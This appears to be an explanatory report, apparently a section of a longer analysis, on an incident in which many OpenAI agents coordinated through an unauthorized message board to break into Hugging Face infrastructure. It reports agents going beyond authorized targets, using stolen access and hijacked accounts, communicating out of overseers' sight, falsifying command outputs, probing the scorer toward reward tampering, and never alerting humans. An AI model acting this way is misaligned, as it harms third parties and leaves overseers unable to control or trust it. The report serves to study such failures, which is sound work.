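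Being in contact wasn't enough to make most agents join the attack. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before one of them showed, early on July 11, that its way into Hugging Face worked. By that afternoon, more than 90% had joined, though some only briefly. The change that day was the availability of a working method, which nearly all of them got from another agent.

### Why they joined

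The investigators used an AI model to label the reasons given in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
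| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target software reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. A lone agent could have had either motive. Assignments and helping peers clearly depend on there being other agents, but each appears in at most a quarter of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent's stated reasons may leave out the influence of seeing hundreds of others do the same thing.

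### Objections

The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same problem but decided to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This second remark is the most direct sign that the example of others weakened an agent's restraint, and it fits the controlled experiments in which accepted cheats made models cheat more. But it is one line from one transcript, and the agent also gave the impossibility of the task as a reason.

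Very few agents held back. One judged another agent's uploads to be malicious and stayed out of the attack. A second avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its stolen access. A third considered emailing a dataset's owner from a hijacked account and asked the board for consent. An agent called 38148C vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the third agent obeyed: "Clear VETO, do not email." 38148C was apparently the same agent that had opened the way into Hugging Face.

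The board could therefore restrain agents as well as encourage them, but it took the place of human supervisors. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. One reasoned, "We can notify? No user." Another decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task.

Agents generally described the others as peers or as a collective. They seldom criticized each other's ethics and complained mostly about coordination. When one agent found that something it had asked others to leave alone had changed, it blamed someone "reckless or malign", in the investigators' paraphrase. Another worried that keeping a discovery to itself would be unfair to agents with their own deadlines, although it also considered the board risky.

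### What training had encouraged

OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official messaging tool. In rare cases during training, models improvised other ways to communicate when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

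Agents also began probing infrastructure outside the task more often during that run. This sometimes earned a reward, as when an agent took control of a machine to change the time on a social media post. OpenAI had built this model partly to improve persistence and collaboration between agents, and had trained it while the earlier message board was in use.

The agents that met in July had therefore already learned to look for others and to cheat. The messages were erased on July 6, but two days later new agents were communicating again by a different method. The incident doesn't show how contact would affect agents that hadn't already learned these habits.

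Two reproductions suggest that agents easily start communicating. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in separate containers, and 35 of them lacked a key they needed. Of those 35, 11 asked for it on a shared board, and all 35 read other agents' posts. No rule forbade messaging, and asking for a missing key isn't cheating.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that agents contacted others much more often when told in their prompt that they had been trained to collaborate. Nearly all the agents in that reproduction tried to cheat, so it is a weak test of whether contact makes cheating more common.

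The agents' instructions and surrounding software also affected how often they attacked infrastructure. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its ordinary product set-up could reduce these attacks during ExploitGym more than 100-fold.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. In a later update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and came to see it as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

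The behaviour looks less exceptional given that several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had shown a general tendency to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly ordinary and for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning.

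The two reports also disagree about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI says the models were trying to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the models were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The difference matters because stealing an answer is reward hacking, while studying the scorer to interfere with it is preparation for reward tampering.

OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to falsify records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified command outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all of them small tests. The two statements may refer to different logs.

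### The missing comparison

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. Those agents might have served as a comparison group, but Wijk and colleagues received transcripts selected mainly because the agents had used the board. Even with the other agents' transcripts, comparing the two groups would have been hard, because the agents that found the board were more likely to have impossible tasks and more time to work on them. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

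The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked almost entirely with data from one week. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them about the agents, some of which were copies of it. OpenAI let them quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest.

They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But the removed material included details of how the main model was trained, and their agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Those details would help separate the effect of meeting other agents from habits the model already had. OpenAI has since encrypted the model and withdrawn it from research, so even its own researchers can't run it on the same tasks without other agents.
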